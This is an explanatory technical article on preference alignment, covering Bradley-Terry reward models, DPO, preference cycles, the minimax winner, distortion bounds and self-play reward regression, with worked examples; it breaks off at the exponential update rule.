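# Iterative reward regression for approximating minimax-optimal policies in preference alignment

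## Preferences, reward models and policy updates

Iterative reward regression is a family of methods for training language models on judgments that one answer is better than another. In each round, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge compares them, and each answer receives a score equal to how often it beats the model's current answers. A regression step then fits the model's probabilities to those scores, producing the model used in the next round.

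The more common approach to preference alignment (training a model on comparisons between answers) makes a stronger assumption, that each answer has one fixed quality score. Engineers estimate that score from the comparisons and train the model to raise it. The assumption fails when the comparisons are circular, with a beating b, b beating c and c beating a. Iterative reward regression is meant to handle that case too. Under certain conditions, the average of its successive models approaches one that no competitor beats more than half the time.

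### Prompts, responses and judgments

A prompt x is the text a user sends, and a response y is the model's whole reply. In this literature, a language model is a *policy* π, a rule that gives each possible response a probability π(y|x). The model writes its reply in small pieces, one after another, but most of the theory treats the finished reply as a single choice.

An annotator, either a person or another language model, reads a prompt x and two responses, y and y', and picks the better one. The *preference function* P(y ≻ y'|x) is the probability that the annotator picks y. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, suggest interpreting it as the chance that a randomly chosen human prefers y. The function only has to satisfy P(y ≻ y'|x) + P(y' ≻ y|x) = 1, which makes the probability 1/2 when a response is compared with itself. It doesn't have to be derived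 from a score for each response.

It is often handier to centre the numbers on zero. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work with the *preference margin*:

l(x,y,y') = 2P(y ≻ y'|x) − 1

The margin runs from −1 (y always loses) to 1 (y always wins), and swapping the two responses changes its sign. A response that wins three out of four comparisons has a margin of 1/2. For two policies, both quantities are averages over pairs of responses, with one response drawn from each policy.

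### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models come from a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 and that resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. Each response has a scalar reward r(x,y), and only the difference between two rewards matters:

P(y ≻ y'|x) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid σ turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, y wins with probability 1/2. If y's reward is higher by log 2, about 0.69, y wins with probability 2/3. Equivalently, the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds that y wins.

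To estimate r, one collects triples of a prompt, a winning response y_w and a losing response y_l, and minimises the log-loss:

L(r) = −E[log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))]

A comparison adds about 0.05 to the loss if the winner's fitted reward is 3 higher than the loser's, and about 3.05 if it is 3 lower. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a given prompt doesn't change any prediction, so comparisons can determine the reward at best up to a constant for each prompt.

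### From a reward to a policy, and back

With a reward in hand, the next job is to change the policy. Simply maximising r is risky, because the estimate is accurate only for responses like those in the data. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training:

maximise over π: E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

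Here y is sampled from π, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_y π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts more probability on responses that π_ref rarely gives. The coefficient β controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

This problem has an exact solution, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the derivation in full. Take one prompt and define

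π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

The divisor Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this expression for r into the objective cancels the π_ref terms and leaves β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and equals zero only when π = π*. So the best policy is π*, which multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

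A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, and annotators prefer the first response two-thirds of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of log 2. The new policy favors the first response by odds of 2 to 1 at β = 1, and by 1,024 to 1 at β = 0.1, the default setting of Rafailov and colleagues. Researchers studying repeated updates usually write the same rule with a step size η = 1/β, so a larger η produces a larger change in the policy.

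The rearranged equation has a second use. It expresses the reward through the policy that is optimal for it, up to the per-prompt constant β log Z(x), which comparisons cannot detect anyway. Any policy π thus carries an *implicit reward*, β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)): the reward for which π would be the exact solution. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, far too many to compute, but it cancels as soon as one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Substituting the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry log-loss gives the loss of Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO:

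L_DPO(π) = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))]

Minimising the DPO loss fits a reward and updates the policy in one step, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Each training pair raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, most strongly when the implicit reward ranks the pair in the wrong order. DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption that a scalar score accounts for the judgments.

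### Where the responses come from

Nothing in the DPO loss says who wrote the responses. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, distinguish three regimes:

- *Offline* training uses a fixed set of responses and judgments and never samples from the model in training.
- *Fully on-policy* training draws responses from the latest policy, updates at once, and discards the data.
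- *Batched on-policy* training draws a large batch from the current policy, trains on it for many steps, perhaps several passes, and only then samples again. It may also mix in responses from elsewhere, such as a stronger model.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with DPO and varied only how often the sampling model received the new weights. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers with a baseline's, the length-adjusted win rate was 27.3% before training and 53.2% after offline DPO. It reached 81.6% with a refresh every ten updates and 83.1% with a refresh at every update. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, offline DPO scored 53.7%, and refreshing every 100 updates scored 58.9%, no worse than refreshing at every update. Fresh responses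 clearly help, but they can come from a slightly outdated model, which is encouraging for methods that work in batches. The experiment did not test circular preferences, since its rewards came from a scalar reward model and from checking the mathematical answers.

### Three groups of voters

The Marquis de Condorcet found in the eighteenth century that majorities can contradict themselves even when no voter does. Take three responses to one prompt and three groups of annotators of equal size:

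| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 3 | c | a | b |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer a to b, groups 1 and 2 prefer b to c, and groups 2 and 3 prefer c to a. Each preference has a two-thirds majority, or a margin of 1/3. Every annotator has a consistent ranking, but the population's preference function is *intransitive* because the majority preferences form a cycle.

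If majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, a score r that matched them would need r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a), which is impossible. Changing the formula that turns scores into probabilities cannot remove this contradiction. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when there are no ties, some score agrees with every majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle.

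The Bradley–Terry model requires more than that, because it must also reproduce the sizes of the majorities. Xing (2026) shows in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that the model fits exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Around the voting circle they add up to 3 log 2, about 2.08. Xing also gives an example with no circle, in which A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B first, even though A beats both B and C more often than not.

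If each pair in the voting circle comes up equally often, symmetry forces the fitted model to give all three responses the same reward, so it predicts 1/2 for every comparison. Other mixes of data give different rewards. Munos and colleagues prove that the fitted model reproduces each response's average win rate against the policy that supplied the data. If this policy gives a half the time, and b and c a quarter each, the average win rates are 12/24 for a, 11/24 for b and 13/24 for c. The model therefore gives c the highest reward, chiefly because c beats the response that came up most. Optimising that reward with a small β produces a policy that gives c almost always, although two thirds of the annotators prefer b to c. The reward fairly summarises how the responses did against the old policy, but it is a poor guide to how they do against the new one.

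Pooling annotators who each rank the options consistently can produce a preference cycle, but only of limited strength. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences "a over b, b over c, c over a", so in any mixture of rankings the three probabilities sum to at most 2. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* includes this bound among its tests of consistent choice. The three groups reach the bound exactly. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 sum to 2.2, so at least some of the annotators who produced them must be inconsistent themselves.

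### How often circles occur

Liu and colleagues show that if at least three people each rank the responses at random, the probability of at least one preference cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The result still holds when some responses are moderately stronger than others. But a single cycle among many responses may do little harm, and in their simulation with three responses, only about 6% of the possible mixtures of rankings produced a cycle.

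Human votes show a small amount of circularity. Xing analysed 15,001 decisive votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two language models. Circular patterns made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with the 2.5% that sampling noise alone would produce on average, and the best scalar fit lost about 0.0034 bits of information per comparison. The analysis compared whole models and pooled votes over many prompts and people, so it does not show how circular the judgments of three answers to one question would be.

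Language models now do much of the annotating, and their preferences look less orderly. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models choose repeatedly between pairs of items in four tasks, while varying the wording, order and labels. They tested a condition that every model of "score plus independent noise" must meet, which is that if i usually beats j and j usually beats k, then i beats k at least as often as the higher of those two rates. All seven models violated it by more than chance allows. This rules out a score with independent noise but does not by itself imply cyclic preferences. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better, as if one model contained the three groups of voters. For Gemma 4 31B, however, a single ranking took essentially all the weight in three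 of the four tasks.

Practitioners know about this limitation and may still use the Bradley–Terry model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on curating preference data, describes the model as a smooth surrogate for a "noisy, partially intransitive preference graph", and its pipeline corrects or down-weights labels that form cycles contradicting a trusted reward model. This is sensible if the cycles are labelling mistakes, but if they reflect real disagreement among annotators, it removes information that a preference function can represent but a score cannot.

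### The problem to solve

When no score explains the preferences, "maximise the reward" is no longer a definite goal, so the goal has to be defined from the preference function itself. The main candidate is the minimax winner, a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against every other policy. Training a policy towards the minimax winner requires a reward that changes as the policy does, because each response is scored by its average margin over the policy's current responses. The update must also be simple enough to repeat many times on a large language model.

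## The minimax winner as the target

For every preference function, there is a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every competitor, even when preferences run in a circle. The proof comes from game theory. In the circle of three voter groups, each fixed answer loses two-thirds of its comparisons with one of the others. But a policy that picks a, b or c at random with equal probability wins exactly half the time against each of them, and therefore against any mixture of them.

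### A game between two policies

Two players each choose a policy for the same prompt. Each policy produces a response, an annotator compares the two, and the first player's payoff is the average preference margin l(π,π'). The second player's payoff is the same number with the opposite sign, so the game is zero-sum. It is also symmetric, because both players have the same options and swapping their policies swaps their payoffs. A *minimax winner* is a policy that does as well as possible against its worst opponent:

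π* = argmax_π min_π' l(π,π')

The minimum runs over competing policies, not over possible reward models as in some robust training methods.

To see what π* can guarantee, let v be the largest margin the first player can secure when the second player sees the first player's policy before choosing. By the minimax theorem, the order of choosing makes no difference, so the first player also gets v when the second player commits first. But the game is symmetric, so a second player who commits first can also secure v, which leaves the first player with −v. Therefore v = −v, which means v is zero and some policy guarantees a margin of at least zero, or a win rate of at least one half. No policy can guarantee more, because every policy ties with a copy of itself.

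The theorem requires the set of policies to contain every mixture of any two of its members and to satisfy a technical condition, compactness. The set of all probability distributions over a finite list of responses qualifies, and limiting response length makes the list finite. The distributions that a single neural network can produce may not qualify, so the guarantee applies to an idealised model that can assign any probability to any response. Swamy and colleagues also prove that the two players can use the same policy in equilibrium, where neither gains by switching, so a single language model can represent the whole solution.

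To test a candidate policy, it is enough to compare it with every single response, because its result against a mixture is an average of its results against the parts. For policies that fall short, the usual measure of distance is the *duality gap*:

gap(π) = max_π' l(π',π) − min_π' l(π,π')

The two terms are the best opponent's margin against π and π's margin against that opponent, so the gap is twice the best opponent's margin. A policy with gap g therefore wins at least 1/2 − g/4 of its comparisons against any opponent. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) similarly set the practical goal of training a policy that, apart from the effect of a KL penalty, wins at least 0.5 − ε of its comparisons against any competitor.

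Germain Kreweras described the minimax winner in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied it in 1984 as the *maximal lottery*, where a lottery is a probability distribution over the candidates in an election. In 2015 Miroslav Dudík and colleagues used it in machine learning under the name *von Neumann winner*. They studied a version of contextual bandits in which a learner sees a situation, picks two options and gets feedback only as a comparison between them. Swamy and colleagues chose "minimax winner" because that name has older roots in social choice theory, the study of voting rules. "Nash policy", as in the Nash learning of Munos and colleagues, is another name for the same equilibrium.

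### When one answer beats all the others

A response that beats every other response more than half the time is a *Condorcet winner*. If one exists, the policy that always gives it beats every other policy on average, so it is the only minimax winner. Liu and colleagues also prove that, when there are no ties, a policy that always gives the same response can be a minimax winner only if that response is a Condorcet winner.

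If one response beats all the others, a cycle among those others doesn't change the minimax winner. In one example, y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁, but y₄ beats all three, with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote. No way of scoring the responses can agree with all of these majorities, but the minimax winner always outputs y₄.

If each response has a true quality score and the better of two responses wins more than half the time, as in the Bradley–Terry model, then the response with the highest score is a Condorcet winner. Without a KL penalty, maximising the reward and solving the game therefore lead to the same policy, so the minimax winner extends the older goal of reward maximisation. With a KL penalty, the two problems can have different solutions, because one weighs the penalty against rewards and the other against win rates.

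If no response beats all the others, and there are no ties, the minimax winner spreads its probability over at least three responses. Liu and colleagues show that the responses always divide into ranked sets, where every member of a higher set beats every member of a lower one. The minimax winner gives probability only to responses in the top set, though not necessarily to all of them. In their example, four responses form a single preference cycle, and the minimax winner assigns probability one third to each of three responses and zero to the fourth.

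### A three-option example

Take three responses to one prompt, with

P(a ≻ b) = 0.9, P(b ≻ c) = 0.7, P(c ≻ a) = 0.6

The majorities form a circle of unequal strength. The margins are l(a,b) = 0.8, l(b,c) = 0.4 and l(c,a) = 0.2.

Suppose a policy gives the three responses with probabilities p_a, p_b and p_c. Its margins are:

- against a: 0.2·p_c − 0.8·p_b
- against b: 0.8·p_a − 0.4·p_c
- against c: 0.4·p_b − 0.2·p_a

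For a minimax winner, none of these can be negative. The first condition gives p_c ≥ 4p_b, the second p_a ≥ p_c/2, and the third p_b ≥ p_a/2. Chaining them together gives p_a ≥ p_c/2 ≥ 2p_b ≥ p_a. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so every inequality in it must be an equality. That leaves p_a = 2p_b and p_c = 4p_b, and since the probabilities sum to one, the only minimax winner is

π* = (2/7, 1/7, 4/7)

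Against a, it wins 2/7 · 0.5 + 1/7 · 0.1 + 4/7 · 0.6 = 3.5/7, exactly one half. The other two checks work out the same way:

| Policy | Win rate against a | Win rate against b | Win rate against c | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Always b | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Always c | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| One third each | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
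| Minimax winner | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In any cycle of three responses, the minimax winner gives each response probability in proportion to the margin between the other two. Here c gets the most, although b beats it 70% of the time, because a's margin over b is the largest. A policy that often chose b would lose badly to a, and c is the only response that beats a.

### What a fitted score ranks first

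Suppose an engineer fits a Bradley–Terry reward to the same preferences, comparing each pair equally often. Against the other two responses, a wins 65% of the time on average, c 45% and b 40%. The best-fitting rewards follow that order, with a about 0.55 above c and 0.69 above b. The fitted model therefore reverses two of the three majorities. It predicts that a beats c 63% of the time, but c actually beats a 60% of the time. It also predicts that c usually beats b, but b wins 70% of those comparisons.

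Training the policy on this reward makes the problem worse. If the reference policy gives all three responses equally often and the KL weight is β = 0.1, the optimal policy answers *a* about 99.5% of the time. A policy that always answers *c* beats it in nearly 60% of comparisons.

This ordering reflects a general result that Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning*. When the compared pairs are a uniform sample, a fitted Bradley–Terry score ranks the responses by their average win rate over all the alternatives. This follows from Munos and colleagues' proof that, at the best fit, a response's predicted average win rate equals its observed one. If all responses face the same opponents (counting a comparison with itself as one half), a higher reward always means a higher predicted average, so ranking by reward matches ranking by observed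 average win rate.

The average win rate is a version of the *Borda count*, a voting rule in which a voter gives each candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows that this rule can overrule a majority even when majority preferences don't form a cycle. If two people rank red first, then green, then blue, and three people rank blue first, then red, then green, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. A model trained on the fitted reward therefore prefers red, although three of the five people put blue first. Blue would win if green were not on the list.

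Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that such a rule also rewards annotators for misreporting their preferences. In the colour example, the three blue supporters could claim to like green better than red. Red's total would then drop from 7 to 4, green's would rise to 5, and blue would win with 6.

The minimax winner depends only on the preference function, so unlike a fitted score, it does not change with how often each pair appears in the data. An algorithm still needs enough comparisons of the relevant responses to find it.

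#### A proof that reward-based training can miss it

Swamy and colleagues prove in Theorem 2.4 that, for some preference function and reference policy, neither reward-based training nor DPO has the minimax winner as its optimum. Their example is another circle, in which response a beats b 70% of the time (a margin of 2/5), b always beats c, and c always beats a. By the rule for circles of three, the minimax winner is proportional to (1, 1, 2/5), which normalizes to (5/12, 5/12, 1/6).

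Reward-based training from a uniform reference policy gives the highest fitted reward to b, which has the best average win rate, 65%. The proof then simplifies the fitted rewards to 0 for a, 1 for b and 0 for c. The optimal policy becomes proportional to (1, e^(1/β), 1), which gives a and c equal probability at every finite β. Under the minimax winner, a is 2.5 times as likely as c, so the two policies can't be the same.

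The simplification is not quite right, but the conclusion does not depend on it. A Bradley–Terry fit ranks c, with an average win rate of 50%, above a, with 35%. The trained policy then chooses c more often than a for any β, while the minimax winner chooses a more often than c.

For DPO, the proof shows that the minimax winner has a higher loss than the untrained reference policy. The minimax winner gives a and b equally often, so its implicit reward is the same for both, and the comparison of a with b contributes log 2 to the loss, as it does under the reference policy. The minimax winner gives both more often than c, so it predicts "b over c" correctly and "c over a" wrongly, by an equal amount. In the log-loss, a wrong prediction adds more than an equally confident correct one removes. The combined loss on these two comparisons is therefore above the reference policy's 2 log 2 for every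 value of β.

Swamy and colleagues describe reward-based methods as picking a "Copeland winner", which normally means the candidate with the most majority wins, but their formula adds up the margins, as the Borda count does. In a cycle of three, every candidate has exactly one majority win, so all three tie under the usual definition. The theorem is an existence result about fitting one reward or one DPO policy to a fixed collection of comparisons, so it does not rule out reaching the minimax winner by collecting new comparisons from each new policy and refitting.

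### Combining the preferences of many people

Training one model on many annotators' judgments amounts to holding an election among responses, so we can ask whether choosing the minimax winner is a good voting rule.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that choosing the minimax winner is the best available voting rule. It elects a Condorcet winner whenever there is one, unlike the Borda count, and it needs only pairwise comparisons, the form most alignment data already take. It also satisfies, in a probabilistic sense, the independence condition that the Borda count broke in the colour example, where adding green changed the choice between red and blue. They cite a 2020 result by Brandl and Brandt that it is the only probabilistic voting rule that meets a stochastic version of the conditions in Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no ordinary voting rule can meet several modest-looking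 conditions at once.

The minimax winner's most important property for language models may be how it treats near-copies, which voting theorists call clones, because a model can word the same answer in many ways. Adding two paraphrases of c to the three-option example gives five responses, three of them equivalent. Response b now averages 55% against the other four, a averages 52.5%, and each version of c averages 47.5%. A score fitted to uniformly sampled pairs now ranks b first, although a beats b nine times out of ten. The minimax winner still returns response a 2/7 of the time, b 1/7 and c 4/7, with c's share divided among its three wordings in any proportion.

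Swamy and colleagues also mention a result from earlier work on voting that if two populations separately have the same minimax winner, so does their union. A developer can therefore merge two preference datasets that share a minimax winner without changing that winner.

#### How much average satisfaction it can lose

Axioms do not show whether people end up with answers they like. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure that directly. In their model, each user i has a utility u_i(y) between 0 and 1 for every response y, and prefers y to y' with probability σ(κ(u_i(y) − u_i(y'))). Each user thus follows a personal Bradley–Terry model. The number κ says how reliably people choose what they like better; at κ = 5, a user who gets utility 1 from one response and 0 from another picks the first 99.3% of the time. (Gölz and colleagues write β for this number, which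 here already stands for the KL weight.)

The *distortion* of a method is the highest average utility that any policy could reach, divided by the average utility that the method's policy does reach, in the worst case over populations and with unlimited comparisons. For the minimax winner it is exactly

D(κ) = (κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ))

This is about 1.08 at κ = 1, 2.5 at κ = 5 and 5 at κ = 10.

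The upper bound has a short proof. Set L = 1/4, the slope of the sigmoid at zero, and ℓ = (σ(κ) − 1/2)/κ, its average slope between 0 and κ. For any two utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(κ(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ κ(L·u − ℓ·v)

The right-hand side is linear, so it keeps its form when averaged over users and responses. Let W(π) be the average utility of a policy π, and let π° be the policy with the highest average utility. The minimax winner π* beats every policy, including π°, at least half the time, so 0 ≤ κ(L·W(π*) − ℓ·W(π°)). Rearranging gives W(π°)/W(π*) ≤ L/ℓ = D(κ). The proof therefore doesn't require knowing which policy is π°.

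No method can do better in the worst case if each user supplies only one comparison. To prove this lower bound, Gölz and colleagues imagine a small minority who get utility 1 from one special response and nothing from the rest, and a majority who get a tiny utility from every response except the special one. With the right group sizes, every comparison in the pooled data is a 50–50 tie. The special response then can't be identified from the data, although its average utility is D(κ) times that of any other, because comparisons record which response people prefer but little about how much it matters to them.

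The Borda count, and with it reward-based training without a KL limit, does worse. Its distortion is at most D(κ)², and for large κ it is at least about κ, twice that of the minimax winner. With a KL limit, the distortion of reward-based training can grow exponentially in κ. In the example behind this result, a response c appears in most of the comparisons, but the reference policy almost never gives it. The KL limit keeps the policy from moving to c, so it has to choose between a and b. The fitted reward mainly reflects how a and b did against c, and a tiny minority who strongly favor b cause it to wrongly rank b above a. Solving the game within the same KL limit keeps the distortion at D(κ).

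This strongly supports the minimax winner as a target, with two reservations. First, the exponential example relies on comparison data that differ greatly from the reference policy's own responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad reward-based training gets when the pairs come from the reference policy itself, which is closer to how careful practitioners work. Second, a worst-case factor of 2.5 still allows a policy to deliver only 40% of the possible utility.

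#### How often there is no single best answer

With unlimited data and no KL penalty, the choice of target changes little when a Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences well. It matters more when there is no Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues, whose result on the growing probability of cycles concerned circles anywhere among the responses, also worked out how fast the Condorcet winner disappears. Suppose m annotators each draw a ranking of n responses at random, with some responses likelier to rank high than others, but only within fixed limits. As n grows, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists falls like

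n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉)

up to logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. For three annotators, that is one over the square root of n. For an even number, or a large odd one, it is close to 1/n. The conclusion holds even if a minority of the annotators vote in any way they like.

The formula's assumption of fixed limits means that no response is ever overwhelmingly better than the typical one, however many responses there are. This does not fit the set of all possible replies to a factual question, because most are wrong or gibberish and annotators would not rank them anything like randomly. So although n is astronomically large for a language model, it doesn't follow that there is almost never a single best answer. The result is more plausible for a large set of competent answers that differ in tone, length or emphasis, where preferences depend on taste. A cycle at the top is likely among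 such answers, but its margins may be tiny, in which case almost any of them would do nearly as well as the minimax winner.

### What a 51% majority can take

The minimax winner's guarantee of winning at least half the time can rest on a narrow majority. If 51% of annotators prefer answer y to every alternative, the minimax winner always gives y, and the other 49% never get the answer they want. If there were only two answers and annotators were evenly split, every policy would be a minimax winner, so a shift of one percentage point is enough to make always giving y the only one.

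Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a case where this would hurt. A company trains a chatbot for college applicants on customer feedback. Most customers come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The trained chatbot stops mentioning the grant, which helps most users slightly and harms a few badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the example to warn about fitted rewards, but a minimax winner would also leave out the grant, since the majority prefers answers without it.

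Defenders of the minimax winner can reply that maximising a reward has the same flaw. With two answers and a 51–49 split, the reward gap is only log(51/49) = 0.04, yet a policy that fully maximises the reward also gives the majority answer y every time. A KL penalty makes the policies from both methods less extreme, but only by keeping them close to the reference policy, whose mix of answers need not be fair.

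Liu and colleagues are more hopeful. Since a Condorcet winner is unlikely among many responses, the minimax winner will usually be a mixture, which they see as a way to preserve minority preferences. But their theorem about ranked sets limits this protection. Suppose 51% of people prefer every answer of one political slant to every answer of the other. The top set then contains only answers of the first slant, and the minimax winner mixes among those alone, however many wordings there are. The mixture preserves variety within the favored slant, but it protects minorities only when majorities conflict.

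The distortion bound helps somewhat, since it limits how much *average* utility a narrow majority can destroy, but Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that it guarantees nothing for any particular group. Their remedy is to stop giving everyone the same policy. Suppose half the users get utility 1 from the first of two answers and 0 from the second, and the other half get the reverse. Every fixed mixture of the two answers then has an average utility of 1/2, while a policy that can tell the groups apart reaches 1 by giving each group the answer it prefers.

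Real groups overlap, so one cannot just solve a separate game for each group, and K groups can produce up to 2^K combinations of memberships, most of them with little data. Brodkey and colleagues give an algorithm that uses one comparison per user to learn a single policy whose answers depend on the user's groups. It bounds how strongly each group could prefer any fixed policy to the learned one, and the bounds hold for all groups at once. Each bound shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of sampled users in the group and grows only slowly with the number of groups. Each group then gets the same distortion limit D(κ), measured against the best fixed policy for that group, and a group whose members share a favourite can get a distortion close to 1.

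A test of this method used human ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per taster. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a single minimax policy. This answers the 51% objection, but only if someone lists the groups in advance and the model has information about who belongs to them when it answers. Those conditions won't always hold. The method would help with the Pell Grant if the chatbot had the family's income.

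Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, similarly object that an average win rate treats a response that half the population loves and half detests the same as one that everybody finds acceptable. They replace the average with a *risk measure*, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes; a common one averages only the worst few per cent. They prove that, with a KL penalty, the modified game still has a unique equilibrium in which both players use the same policy, so one model can still train against itself. In their experiments, the risk-adjusted policies were preferred about as often as the ordinary ones and did better on safety.

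Their main analysis, however, applies the risk measure to the opponent's responses, so it penalises an answer that beats some rival answers easily and loses badly to others. The general form of their method can also cover disagreement between people by applying the risk measure across annotators or groups, but this again requires data that record who gave each judgement.

### Answers drawn by lot

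When there is no Condorcet winner, the minimax winner picks its answer at random, which a critic would see as a refusal to decide. Two people who ask the same question can get different answers. In the three-option example, one user in seven gets b, which nine out of ten annotators consider worse than a.

Language models already sample their replies at random, so a randomised policy is nothing new. The stronger defence of randomising is that any fixed choice is arbitrary when preferences form a circle. In a perfect circle like that of the three voter groups, the fitted rewards should be equal, but Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that noise in training will leave one response slightly ahead. Optimisation then makes the policy choose that response almost every time. Swamy and colleagues raise the same worry about two options that each please half the population. The minimax winner solves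 the problem in the perfect circle, where its only solution is to give each response a probability of one third, but not with two tied options, where it permits any policy, including one that always picks the same option.

The guarantee also applies only before an answer is drawn. No single alternative named in advance can beat the minimax winner more than half the time, but after the draw, most annotators would prefer a particular other answer. If the policy gives a, 60% would prefer c; if it gives b, 90% would prefer a; and if it gives c, 70% would prefer b. Weighted by how often each answer appears, these figures average 70%, compared with 60% for a policy that always gives a. Someone who cares about complaints after the fact therefore has a reason to choose a fixed answer, since the minimax winner is not designed for that goal.

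The minimax winner's probabilities also don't measure quality. Suppose a improved so much that it beat b every time instead of nine times in ten, with the other two comparisons unchanged. The minimax winner would become (1/4, 1/8, 5/8), so a's probability would fall from 2/7 to 1/4. A stronger a makes b riskier to give, and probability moves to c, the only response that beats a. This makes sense as game strategy, but it would be hard to explain to a user as a judgment about which answer is best.

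## A reward defined by the current policy

When preferences run in a circle, the value of a response depends on its opponents. In the three-option example, c does well against a policy that mostly gives a and badly against one that mostly gives b. Swamy and colleagues build this dependence into the reward. If π_t is the policy at round t of training, the reward of a response is its average margin over the policy's own responses:

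r_t(x,y) = Σ_y' π_t(y'|x) · l(x,y,y')

The *policy-dependent reward* of a response measures how often it beats the current policy's output. It runs from −1 to 1, and a response that wins 60% of its comparisons has a reward of 0.2. Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO) makes responses with high rewards more likely, recomputes every reward against the new policy, and repeats.

### How it differs from a fixed reward

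The average reward of the policy's own responses is always zero:

Σ_y π_t(y) · r_t(y) = Σ_y Σ_y' π_t(y) · π_t(y') · l(y,y') = 0

Each pair of responses appears twice in the double sum, with opposite signs, so the terms cancel and the average reward stays at zero however much the model improves. Engineers therefore can't track progress by watching the average reward rise during training, as they can with a fixed reward model. They have to measure progress against something other than the current policy, such as an earlier version of the model.

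The individual rewards usually change when the mix of opponents changes. In the three-option example, any change in the policy changes at least one reward. In larger problems, however, shifting probability between responses that are equally likely to beat any given opponent, such as two paraphrases, leaves every reward unchanged.

Suppose we computed the rewards once, against the policy that gives a, b and c equally often, and then kept them fixed. Response a would have the highest reward, 0.2, and 30 updates with step size 1 would produce a policy that gives a 99.96% of the time. With the policy-dependent reward, once the policy gives almost nothing but a, the rewards are close to 0 for a, −0.8 for b and 0.2 for c, so the next updates favour c.

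A win rate against a fixed reference model also comes from comparisons, but it is still a fixed reward because the opponent never changes. Against a reference that gives the three responses equally often, "always a" wins 60% of the time and the minimax winner only 50%, although c beats "always a" in 60% of comparisons. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) train a model by comparing its responses with one another, but the AlpacaEval scores they report are win rates against one fixed model, GPT-4 Turbo. A higher score of this kind doesn't necessarily mean that a policy is closer to the minimax winner.

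If the preferences come from a score, as in the Bradley–Terry model, a response with a higher score has a higher r_t against every policy. The rewards still change from round to round, but the ranking of responses doesn't, and training moves the policy toward the response with the highest score.

Even then, the choice of reward can affect training. In an image-generation experiment, *Pref-GRPO* (2025) converted an ordinary reward model's scores into win rates within each group of generated images and trained on the win rates. Maximising the scores directly had made the images drift towards a dark style, and training on win rates substantially reduced the drift. One plausible reason is that a win rate has a ceiling, so an image that already beats the rest of its group gains nothing from a higher score. This result concerns one symptom in one kind of model and does not involve circular preferences.

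### Two rounds of the three-option example

SPO can use many update rules. For a single choice among responses, Swamy and colleagues use the *exponential update*:

π_{t+1}(y|x) = π_t(y|x) · exp(η · r_t(x,y)) / Z_t(x)

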